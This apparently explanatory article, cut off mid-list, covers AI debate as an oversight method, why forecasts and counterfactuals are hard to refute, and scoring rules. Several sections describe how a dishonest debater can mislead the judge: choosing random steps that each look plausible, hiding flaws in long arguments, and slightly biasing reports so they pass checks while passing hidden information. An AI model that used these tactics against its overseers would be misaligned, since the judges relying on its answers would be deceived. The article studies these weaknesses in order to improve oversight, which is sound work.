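# Refuting forecasts, counterfactuals and other unresolved claims in AI debate

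## What is AI debate, and which claims cannot be settled when the judge decides?

AI debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which aims to let a limited overseer check work they could not have done alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who wins. Training then reinforces whatever the winner did. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the debaters as reducing a hard question, step by step, to disagreements that the judge can resolve. Some disagreements cannot be reduced this way because the event that would settle them lies in the future or will never happen.

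### The game

The simplest version runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. The instruction to the judge can be as plain as "pick whoever told you the most useful true thing".
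5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

After training, developers can stop at step 2 and simply take the answer. The debate exists to shape the system that gives it.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Training needs this claim to hold because the judge's verdict is the only source of reward, and nobody involved has the correct answers to check it against. If a debater with a false answer could usually beat an honest opponent, training would produce better liars, and the developers would see only a rising win rate. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, false answers lose, and a debater does best by opening with the truth. Irving and colleagues hope that this makes honesty the equilibrium of the game,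 meaning that neither debater can gain by departing from it alone. They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Their clearest example comes from arithmetic. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, says how many prime numbers lie below a million and how many of those lie below half a million. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves must be wrong, and Bob, her opponent, picks a half with a wrong count. Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, Bob again picks a part with a wrong count, and after about twenty rounds they disagree only over whether one particular number is prime. The judge checks that number, and so can catch a false total without being able to count all the primes.

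"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and when the pixels were picked at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge sided with the true digit on 88.9% of the images. This supports the central claim, but in an easy setting. The lying debater could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them, and every argument rested on evidence that already existed and could be shown to the judge.

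### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate in ordinary language with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. If the debate stopped here, the judge would pick Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali.

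The debate ends when one side believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty is a poor signal for when to stop, because the judge felt fairly sure after every move and was missing something each time. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and summer temperatures. A debater who abandons its line loses. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", Bob should have won, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. Following one line allows debates to stay short. If both sides are strong, Alice's choice of the passport as her best objection is evidence that her others were weaker.

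At the end of the passport dispute, the judge can check Bob's last statement against the processing time the passport office publishes, then use a calendar to see whether two weeks fit before the flight. Strictly, whether this particular passport arrives on time is a small forecast. But Bob's claim is about the service as it exists today, so the published time settles the dispute unless Alice has a concrete reason to keep objecting, such as a known backlog.

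Suppose Bob had argued instead that "you would enjoy Bali more". The judge has taken neither trip, and even after a week in Bali would not know how Alaska would have been. The debaters can still offer evidence. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a later account of debate for a non-technical audience, extends the example with such arguments: Bali is too hot, but you prefer too hot to too cold; Alaska is pleasant in summer, but it's January. The judge can check the date just as they can check the passport rules, and can more or less vouch for the preference. Yet the judge could accept every one of these statements and still be wrong about which trip would have been more fun. The debate cannot end in a single checkable fact that settles the question, so a debater who doubts the conclusion can keep doubting it without contradicting any of the evidence.

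*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists "some checkable facts" among the requirements for a useful debate experiment. For example, if two debaters have seen a coin land but the judge never will, they cannot usefully argue about the result. The article also explains that people want debate for problems with no other source of truth, since developers who had one would train on it directly. Debate therefore has to start from premises that someone can check and reach conclusions that no one can.

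The problem matters because overseers want AI advice on decisions whose results come late or never, such as which research direction to fund or which safeguard to drop. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical research agent that is trained by debate and then used on questions nobody can directly verify. They concede that evidence of good human judging in mathematics may not carry over to such questions. If persuasive falsehoods win those debates, overseers have no other way to find out.

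### Four kinds of unresolved claim

A claim resolves when an event or observation settles whether it was true. It is unresolved at the time of a debate if nothing observable at that time settles it. A claim can be resolved even if the judge does not know the answer. In the vacation example, the judge did not know how long expedited service takes, but the passport office did.

Short-horizon forecasts are the mildest case. In the early 2010s IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether the Assad regime in Syria would collapse in 2013. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that the organisers wanted rapid feedback on accuracy, so they picked questions that would resolve soon and looked neither hopeless nor obvious (experts put the events between 10% and 90% likely beforehand). The Syria question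 resolves on a known date, provided that someone has clearly defined what counts as a collapse. A judge who must decide immediately can't use the eventual answer, but a training process could in principle wait for it.

Long-horizon forecasts also resolve, but too late to be useful to the people who asked. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Someone may eventually be able to count the deaths, but the forecaster, the judge and the developers will have died by then. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the objection that it may take centuries to find out which forecasters judge rare events well, and that even then the evidence would come from a single run of history. There is no sharp line between short-horizon and long-horizon forecasts. Two years is a short horizon for a historian but a long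 one for a developer who retrains a model every few months.

Counterfactual claims never resolve. One example is the claim that fewer Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 if the federal government had imposed a mask mandate that spring. Researchers can compare places with different rules, and a good study should influence a reasonable judge. But nobody will observe 2020 with the mandate in place, so no observation will settle the claim the way the end of 2013 settled the question about Assad.

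Policy-consequence claims say what would follow if someone took a certain action. They are the hardest to classify because their status depends on a decision that nobody has yet made. Karger and colleagues, for example, ask whether doubling US funding for the World Health Organization in 2021 and 2022 would change the chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people in 2023. If the government never doubles the funding, the claim about what the extra money would have done is never settled. If it does, we know by the end of 2023 whether a pandemic killed more than a million people, but how likely those deaths would have been without the money is now a counterfactual question. Similarly, "You would enjoy Bali more" is a policy-consequence claim until the judge books a flight, and after that it is partly a counterfactual.

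Karger and colleagues think this explains why forecasting tournaments have had so little influence on policy. Tournament organisers ask questions that can be resolved, while governments mostly need to know what effects their options would have, and such questions can rarely be resolved objectively.

### How to score a forecast that does resolve

Forecasters normally state probabilities, and a single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong. Events correctly given an 80% chance should still fail to happen one time in five. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many resolved forecasts, and two separate properties matter.

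Calibration means that events given probability $p$ happen in about a fraction $p$ of cases. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate discrimination with two hypothetical forecasters, modelled roughly on tournament results. One has the skill of a "superforecaster", one of the small group of entrants who did best year after year. If that forecaster sets the threshold for raising an alarm so as to catch half of the real events, it raises false alarms on 16% of the non-events. The ordinary forecaster, catching the same share of real events, raises false alarms on 31%.

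A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Write $p$ for the stated probability, and let $y = 1$ if the event happens and $y = 0$ if it does not. The two most common rules are the Brier score,

$$S_{\text{Brier}} = (p - y)^2,$$

and the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$S_{\log} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } y = 1 \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if } y = 0. \end{cases}$$

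Both are penalties, so lower is better.

Both are also proper scoring rules: stating one's real probability gives the best expected score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The property is easy to verify for his score. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$ expects a penalty of

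$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when $p = q$. For a forecaster who believes 80%, the expected penalty is 0.16 for an honest report and about 0.196 for a report of 99%. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between $p$ and $y$, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of $0.8 - 0.6p$ and would do best to report 100%. Counting right and wrong calls is not much better. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) classes that rule as proper but not strictly proper, because the score depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. A forecaster who believes 80% therefore has the same expected score whether they report 51%, 80% or 99%.

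As an example, Ann, Ben and Cat each forecast ten yes-or-no questions, five of which turn out to be yes. Ann gives every question a 50% chance of yes. Ben gives 80% to five questions, four of which turn out to be yes, and 20% to the other five, one of which turns out to be yes. Cat divides the questions as Ben does but gives 99% and 1%.

| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
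|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% on all ten | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Ben | 80% on five, 20% on five | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Cat | 99% on five, 1% on five | 0.196 | 0.929 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless because she cannot tell one question from another. Ben is calibrated and discriminates, while Cat discriminates as well as Ben but is badly overconfident. The Brier score, where lower is better, can be split into parts that reflect these differences. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives it as uncertainty, minus resolution (another word for discrimination), plus calibration error, a formula that goes back to Murphy in 1973. Uncertainty is a property of the questions, so here it is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for everyone. Discrimination lowers Ben's and Cat's scores by $(0.8 - 0.5)^2 = 0.09$ each, and overconfidence raises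 Cat's by $(0.99 - 0.8)^2 \approx 0.036$.

Cat beats Ann on the Brier score but comes last on the logarithmic score, because her two confident misses each add about 4.6 to her penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so whoever picks the rule also decides which mistakes count most. The choice is serious for rare disasters. Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for these because it heavily penalizes a forecaster for dismissing something that then occurs.

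Both formulas contain the outcome $y$. For the Assad question, $y$ was known within a year or so. For deaths from pandemics over the next century, $y$ will be known too late to reward anyone, and for the mask mandate that never happened, $y$ does not exist. The debate game can always assign a reward, because the judge can return a verdict on any claim. A debater arguing about the mask mandate is rewarded as soon as the judge decides, and no later event will change that reward.

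## What does it mean to call a forecast false before the outcome is known?

A judge can always return a verdict, but the verdict rewards honesty only if the opponent has something to point to when a claim is false. If Alice misstates the number of primes below a million, her answer is false in three senses: the number is wrong, anyone with a computer can produce evidence against it, and, if she is a capable debater, she knows it is wrong. A forecast can be false in some of these senses but not others, and an opponent can expose only some of them before the event.

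### Three ways for a 70% forecast to be false

Suppose Bob tells the judge that there is a 70% chance that an expedited passport will arrive before the flight to Bali. Alice calls this false. She could mean that

- the forecast will *fail*: the flight leaves and the passport isn't there;
- the forecast is *unsupported*: the evidence available today points to some other probability. Perhaps the passport office has published last month's figures, and only 40% of expedited passports arrived in the time the judge has left;
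- the forecast is *insincere*: Bob's own estimate is 40%, and he says 70% because he is defending Bali.

Each can happen without the others. If the office's figures support 70%, Bob may read them correctly and believe them, and the passport may still arrive a day late. He may also misread 40% as 70% and believe it, and the passport may arrive on time by luck. Or he may wrongly think the chance is 40%, say 70% to win the debate, and happen to give the number the evidence supports.

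Meteorologists have long made part of this distinction. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement), quality (the forecast matches what happened) and value (the forecast benefits the people who use it). Murphy does not list fit with the evidence available at the time as a separate criterion. Perhaps weather forecasters need it less, since they soon learn the outcome and a year of forecasts shows who reads the evidence well. A judge who must decide today about a claim that resolves in 2060 has to rely almost entirely on how well the claim fits the evidence available now.

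Alice cannot use the failure of Bob's forecast against him before it happens. She can argue that the passport will be late, but she can only support this with evidence available today, such as a backlog, a strike or a public holiday, so she is arguing that Bob's 70% is unsupported. If no such evidence exists, her claim is only a guess, even if the passport does turn out to be late.

Even after the event, an unlikely outcome doesn't by itself show that a forecast was wrong. Nate Silver's forecast for the 2016 US election gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance and Hillary Clinton about 70%. When Trump won, many people blamed Silver. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Can We Trust the Polls?* he replied that the forecast had done a great job, because very few others had given Trump as much as 30%. The comparison is fair, since Trump's win was thirty times as likely under Silver's forecast as under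 one that gave him 1%. But in October 2016, a judge hearing Silver debate a forecaster who gave Trump 1% could not have used the result, and would have had only the polls and the reasons for trusting or distrusting them.

A debater can sometimes expose an opponent's insincere forecast. If the evidence doesn't support Bob's number, Alice can argue against it without discussing his motives. If the evidence does support it, she needs to know what Bob believes. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the internal numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. They expect this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Alice would then know that Bob privately thinks the probability is 40%, but the judge would still have only her word for it. Cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of the same debater,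 can expose some insincere forecasts when the copies contradict each other.

### What a refutation needs

The hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one depends on three premises:

1. Every false claim has a flaw: its defender must at some point say something that is wrong on the evidence available now.
2. The opponent can find the flaw.
3. The judge can check the flaw once the opponent points to it.

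Whether a claim has a flaw and whether the judge can check it are separate questions. Irving and colleagues also use the example of a coin that is never revealed to the judge. If both debaters saw it land tails, the opponent knows exactly what is wrong with "heads", but the judge can't check. If nobody has tossed the coin yet, "heads" has no flaw to find, and the debaters know no more than the judge.

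The judge doesn't need to check much, as long as they could. Irving and colleagues also built a game in which two human debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she told the truth. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in informal play. The threat of revealing one pixel discourages debaters from lying even in the many statements that the judge never checks. Debaters can't make that threat about an unrevealed coin, or about next year's election until it happens.

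The four kinds of unresolved claim run into trouble at different premises.

Short-horizon forecasts break the premise that every false claim has a flaw if "false" means that the event will go the other way. A well-supported 70% forecast that is going to fail has nothing wrong with it today. If "false" means unsupported, these forecasts can satisfy all three premises, because Alice can find the passport office's figures and the judge can read them.

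Long-horizon forecasts also make it harder for the opponent to find the flaw in an argument. Alice may have all the evidence about pandemics over the next century and still not know which of Bob's inferences from it is wrong, because too few such forecasts have resolved for anyone to learn which inferences tend to fail. If Bob's argument is long, she may even be sure that it contains an error but be unable to find it, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

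The judge's check doesn't work for counterfactuals, and waiting doesn't help. Suppose Bob claims that a mask mandate in spring 2020 would have saved 50,000 American lives, and Alice points to two similar states that had different rules and nearly the same death rate. The judge can confirm the death rates, but not that the states were similar in every way that matters.

A claim about what a policy would cause raises the same problem as a forecast if someone adopts the policy, because the outcome is not yet known when the judge rules. If nobody adopts it, there is never an outcome for the judge to check. The verdict itself may determine whether anyone adopts the policy.

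Vague claims of any kind are hard to refute, because a debater can only show a flaw in a definite claim. In the handwritten-digit experiment, the lying debater had to name one false digit in advance. When Irving and colleagues dropped that rule and let the liar win on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell from 88.9% to 74.4%. A debater defending the forecast "the regime will face serious instability" has similar freedom, because they can decide later what it meant.

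Refuting a forecast before its outcome is known can only mean showing that the evidence doesn't support its probability. The honest debater is the one whose probability best fits the evidence, even if the outcome they thought less likely happens.

### Bisection, and what random steps do to it

Some forecasts are easy to refute in advance. Suppose two debaters disagree about where a planet will be in a million hours, or about 114 years. Both accept its current position and velocity, and a known rule gives its motion from one hour to the next. They can use bisection, the same halving that caught the false prime count. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single hour, which the judge can calculate to refute the false forecast.

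It works because the simulation is deterministic. Irving and colleagues point out that if each step contains noise, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the end result is not.

A random walk starts at zero and moves up or down by 1 on each of 100 fair coin flips. Alice wants the judge to believe that it will end far above zero, so she describes a walk in which every step goes up. Bob starts the bisection, and Alice says the walk stood at +50 after 50 steps, +75 after 75 and +88 after 88. Within seven rounds they reach a single step, such as the one from +88 to +89. The judge finds nothing wrong with it, because the rule allows a step up and each one has a probability of one half.

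Bob can find the flaw in Alice's forecast only in the total. Each step has mean 0 and variance 1, so the total of 100 steps has mean 0, variance 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Alice's +100 is ten standard deviations above the mean. Only one path ends there, while about $10^{29}$ paths end at zero, and 96% of walks end between −20 and +20. Bob can't object that her exact path is improbable, because every path has the same probability, $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$.

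Alice could choose a less extreme path. About one fair walk in 35 ends at +20 or higher. Presenting one of these as typical would still mislead the judge, but Bob's complaint would be much weaker, because an honest debater who drew a path at random would sometimes draw one like it.

Irving and colleagues say that an honest debater could sometimes expose a misleading path by picking a metric that evolves implausibly, as the total does here. They do not believe that such "implausibility witnesses" exist in general. One possible reason for doubt is that a dishonest Bob who may choose the metric after seeing the path can make any path look impossible, however ordinary it is. In the walk, he can score +1 for each step that matches the path and −1 for each step that doesn't. The path itself then scores +100, ten standard deviations from the mean, exactly like Alice's total. The total is a fair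 metric because the judge cared about it before seeing any path. For a complicated forecast, the judge may not know in advance what to care about.

Irving and colleagues consider two other repairs but leave the problem open. Fixing the random numbers as part of the question makes the simulation deterministic again, but they think practical systems probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game, especially if the environment is chaotic. Alternatively, Bob could answer Alice's path with a second plausible path that points to a different decision. This would be evidence that sample paths can't settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could do the same against a reasonable sample.

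Arguments about real forecasts often look like Alice's walk. Someone describes how a government will fall. A general defects, the capital loses power, and a neighbour sends troops. Each event is plausible given the one before, and by the end the collapse seems likely. An opponent who checks each event may find no false step.

### Stating a probability for every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, offer an answer for random steps. The name refers to a limit on work for both sides. The judge makes few queries, and the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, whereas the 2018 theory allowed debaters unlimited computation. In their protocol for random steps, Alice claims that a long procedure will probably end in "yes", and Bob disputes it. At each step:

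1. Alice states the probability that the step comes out as 1 (in the walk, "up").
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the step is a 1.
3. Bob may stop the debate and say that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then samples that one step many times and compares the frequency with her number. If they are too far apart, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

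If Bob never stops the debate, the last step decides it.

Alice no longer controls the noise, because Bob adds a random number to hers and the sum is random whatever she picks. She can lie only about the probabilities. If she states 90% for each flip of a fair coin, the walk will drift to about +80, but Bob can stop at any flip and have the judge toss the coin.

In the theory, the judge samples from an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no and stands for human raters or other sources such as search results and sensor readings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan is to collect the existing studies, drop any with a clear methodological flaw, and analyse the rest. Alice says there is a 75% chance that a human would find such a flaw in a particular study. Bob stops the debate, and human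 raters examine the study. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. Her claim is about what people think of the study, so the judge can check it today by asking them.

The protocol provably guarantees that if the answer is yes, an honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time against any opponent, and if it is no, any opponent wins at most 2/5 of the time against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between these win rates.

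The proof requires the conclusion to be robust. If each oracle probability changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of the final answer must change by less than $K\varepsilon$, for some reasonably small $K$. The average answer in a large survey is robust in this way. Whether the number of yes answers is odd is not, since one changed answer flips it. The judge's sample size depends on $K$:

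$$r = 192\,d^2 \ln 100, \qquad d = \lceil 150K \rceil.$$

With $K = 1$, the formula gives about 20 million samples of the disputed step. For whether the 100-step walk ends above zero, $K$ is about 8 and the formula gives about 1.3 billion, so the judge would do better to simulate the walk. The protocol saves work only if $K$ grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps, and for this question $K$ grows in proportion to that square root. The protocol saves work on very long arguments whose conclusions depend little on small errors in the probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies a related condition, called stability, in a newer protocol.

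The check also allows small errors, because Alice loses only if the sampled frequency differs from her stated probability by at least $1/(4d)$, which is 1/600 when $K = 1$. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can bias its reports slightly without hurting its chances of winning, and can use the bias to pass the judge information unrelated to the question. A slightly insincere probability can therefore pass the check even when the judge can sample as often as the theory requires.

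### A future that happens once

The protocol needs an oracle whose responses are independent, even when the same query is repeated, an assumption Holland and colleagues state explicitly. Coin flips satisfy it, and so do answers from a large pool of raters. But whether the Assad regime collapsed in 2013 has only one answer, so reading a second newspaper in January 2014 doesn't produce a second sample.

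Suppose the judge could look ahead to the end of 2013 as often as they liked. They would see the same thing every time, so the frequency of the predicted event would be exactly 0 or 1, and a debater who had said 70% would lose either way. So would any debater who honestly expressed doubt. The check measures how often something happens across repetitions, while the 70% described how much the debater could tell from the evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, as future work, distinguishing uncertainty due to inherent randomness from uncertainty due to the verifier's lack of knowledge. A coin under a cup is an example of the second kind. Its probability of heads is 50% for anyone who hasn't looked, but lifting the cup a thousand times shows the same face every time.

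The judge could instead ask a thousand raters whether the regime will fall, but then the debaters are forecasting the raters' answers. If most raters share a mistake, the debater who predicts that mistake beats the one who follows the evidence. The judge could also sample similar cases that have already resolved, such as earlier governments that faced civil wars. These are much better evidence, but the debaters will then argue about which cases are similar, and the protocol can settle that argument only by going back to the raters.

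### "Nobody can know"

If the evidence doesn't settle a question, perhaps a debater should say so. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward debaters who admit ignorance if they successfully argue that their ignorance is justified. Without that condition, "I don't know" would win every debate. In the vacation debate, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with any confidence. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, and an advantage of Alaska that the judge can't compare with it would count as offsetting it.

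Another example is a board game that may take very many moves. The debaters have room for 100 moves, and Alice says the game will take longer than that to decide. They play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the game could be decided in that many. If he can't, Alice was justified in not knowing who would win.

Forecasts don't offer a test like this. A claim like "Nobody can know whether the regime will fall" is true of almost every forecast worth debating, and a judge who accepts it as a justification will always award the win to the debater who pleads ignorance. Irving and colleagues recognize that debate is useless if the best play is to argue that we can never know anything for certain. They also note that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance constantly, but might not notice if a debater claimed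 to know something when it should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out. This second failure looks worse for unresolved claims, because no outcome arrives in time to prove the confident debater wrong.

One safeguard is to make a debater who pleads ignorance state a probability, since even 50% is a claim. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) rejects the charge that forecasters "gave up" in 2024 by calling the US presidential race close to even. Bookmakers offer even odds when two teams look equally strong, and the National Weather Service sometimes announces a 50% chance of rain. In both cases the number is the forecaster's best estimate. A 50% forecast favours neither side, so no outcome can count against it, but it can still be unsupported. If about one government in twenty in Assad's position had fallen within a year, a debater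 who answered 50% because "who knows?" would be badly wrong on the evidence. The opponent could show this before the year ended by counting the cases, as long as the judge accepted which governments to count.

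## Can a forecast be broken into facts that can be checked today?

The debate about counting primes works because the counts for the two halves add up exactly to the total. A debater can also split a forecast, usually into the probabilities of the things that have to happen first, which are then multiplied. The smaller claims and the rule that combines them make up a decomposition. Multiplying probabilities is as exact as adding counts. But when the splitting stops, only some of the pieces are facts that anyone can look up, and the rest are still forecasts.

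### The procedure

1. The debaters fix the question and its resolution criteria before anyone states a probability.
2. One debater splits the forecast into conditions that must all hold, and words each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have held.
3. For each condition, the debater gives a base rate (how often it held in similar past cases), any current measurement that bears on it, and a probability.
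4. The debater marks each sub-claim as a present fact, a past frequency, a causal link or a still-future event.
5. The opponent attacks one sub-claim, or the rule that combines them, and the debate continues on that point alone.

Setting the criteria takes more work than it sounds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked forecasters whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the human population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. For each of their other questions, they drafted several wordings and looked for cases where a wording would resolve as "yes" when the event they cared about had not happened, or "no" when it had.

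### A bridge by 2030

As an invented example, a town plans a new bridge, and the question is whether cars will be crossing it on 31 December 2030. Alice says 28% and Bob says 60%. Alice gives this decomposition:

| Condition | Past cases | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Funding: the council votes the money by the end of 2027 | Councils in the region funded 40 of 50 schemes at this stage | 0.8 |
| Start: if funded, work begins by June 2028 | 28 of 40 funded schemes started within six months | 0.7 |
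| Opening: if work starts by then, the bridge opens by the end of 2030 | 20 of 40 bridges this size opened within 30 months | 0.5 |

The product is $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.28$. Each probability has to assume that the conditions above it are met. If Alice had used the share of all proposed schemes that start on time, including those that were never funded, she would have counted the risk of no funding twice.

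Bob's three factors must average at least 0.84 to multiply to 0.60, so he can't accept most of Alice's table. Even if funding and a prompt start were certain, her 0.5 for the opening would cap the forecast at 50%, so he has to dispute that number. If he changed only that number, the opening would need a probability of $0.60/0.56$, or about 1.07. Bob therefore has to argue that builders finish on time more often than her 40 bridges suggest, and that the funding or the start is likelier than she says. Alice can ask him for cases that support both claims.

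Bob could attack the combining rule instead. He could argue that the national government would pay if the council refused, or that the builders could start late and still finish on time. The council refuses in 20% of cases and work starts late in another 24%, so something goes wrong in 44% of cases. To make up the missing 32 percentage points, the bridge would have to open on time in about 73% of those cases, compared with 50% of the cases where nothing had gone wrong. Even a judge who knows nothing about bridges can see that a setback shouldn't make an on-time opening more likely.

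If Bob had said 35%, Alice would be in a much weaker position. He could get there by raising each factor by 0.05:

$$0.85 \times 0.75 \times 0.55 \approx 0.35.$$

This is a quarter higher than her forecast, and she can't refute any of the three changes. A frequency of 20 out of 40 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so 0.55 is consistent with her data. She would need about 400 bridges for a gap of 0.05 to equal two standard errors. Lowering each factor by 0.05 gives 22%, which is just as hard to refute. Her decomposition is good evidence against a forecast of 60% but almost none against one of 35%. Longer chains let these small errors add up further and give a dishonest debater more places to hide a large one.

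### The links are forecasts too

Alice's evidence is all past frequencies, which the judge can check against public records. She could add present facts, for example that seven of the eleven councillors have told the local paper they will vote for the bridge. But the forecast also depends on this bridge going roughly as the other forty did, which the judge can't check in any record.

Suppose Bob accepts every count but replies that builders put up those bridges when steel was cheap. His objection combines a causal claim (expensive steel delays bridges) with a forecast (steel will be expensive in 2029). Alice can split it again, into what drives the steel price and how builders respond to it, but this only produces more causal claims and smaller forecasts. So at some point the debaters have to stop and ask the judge to accept a forecast.

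Still, the smaller forecast is often easier to argue about than the original. A claim that expensive steel delays bridges applies to many bridges, including some already built. Alice can take the bridges begun before 2015, work out how many were late, and see how well that share predicts delays among later bridges. Bob can run the same test on his rule about steel. The comparison is fair only if the debaters agree which bridges count before they look at the results. Otherwise each will choose the cases that suit them.

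### Links that past cases support

Economists have worked out a strict version of this test for policies with slow effects. A job-training programme may change people's employment for a decade, but officials have to decide sooner whether to extend it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine early results into a forecast of the late one. They start with two sets of data. In an experiment on the programme, researchers know who took part and how people did in the first year or so, but the late results don't exist yet. In older records about other people, they know the early and the late results but not who took part in anything. The method has three steps:

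1. Using the older records, estimate the late outcome to expect for a person with given early results and a given background. This estimate is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of the people who did not get the programme from the average of those who did. The difference is the forecast of the long-term effect.

For example, suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. The forecast is that smaller classes raise graduation by $4 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1 = 4$ percentage points.

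Both inputs can be checked, but the link between them depends on two assumptions. Surrogacy means that the early measures capture the programme's whole effect, so people with the same background and early results do equally well later whether or not they got the programme. Comparability means that early results predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data. Smaller classes could break surrogacy by teaching children something that raises their later earnings but doesn't show up in test scores. Athey and colleagues also describe a clickbait advert, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying. If the older records come from honest adverts, where clicks do go with purchases, the index will predict sales that never happen. Adding more early measures, such as time spent on the website, reduces the error but doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds.

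Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions can't be tested with the two datasets. Nobody in either dataset has both a known treatment and a known late outcome, so the data fit any claim about a hidden route from the programme to the outcome. If Bob says smaller classes work through perseverance, Alice can't refute him with these data.

She could refute him with a finished experiment. In the late 1980s, researchers ran a randomised trial of California's GAIN programme, which helped welfare recipients find work, and followed people for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the late results for one county, Riverside, and built an index from three other places, ignoring who had taken part there. Over the full nine years, the programme raised employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares two ways of forecasting this figure from early results, in percentage points.

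| Quarters of early results used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect faded, so projecting the first six quarters forward would have given a forecast of nearly twice the true effect. The index came close to the true effect using the same six quarters.

Because the late results existed, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions directly. Among people with the same first-quarter employment and background, those in the programme still worked about 5 percentage points more over the nine years, so one quarter doesn't capture the whole effect. Matching on six quarters cut the gap to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The forecast was close even though the comparability assumption held less well. Similar people in Riverside and elsewhere differed by about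 1 point in long-run employment, a small gap but too large to put down to chance.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a sceptic rejects surrogacy, the same six quarters of data show only that the effect lies between −18.6 and +12.4 points. If the sceptic accepts surrogacy but rejects comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Without the link, the facts and frequencies can't show whether the programme helped or harmed people. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched the long-term results of finished experiments. In a debate, Alice could cite an entry as evidence for her link, and Bob would have to say how the new programme differs. GAIN is one programme in one state, so evidence from it would help her more with another job-search scheme than with a policy on AI.

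### Links with no past cases

Nobody can look up how often a technology has driven humanity extinct. McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), chose this kind of question deliberately. They wanted to find nearer events whose outcomes would tell people the most about whether AI causes extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each:

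1. The interviewer asks for the probability of extinction by 2100.
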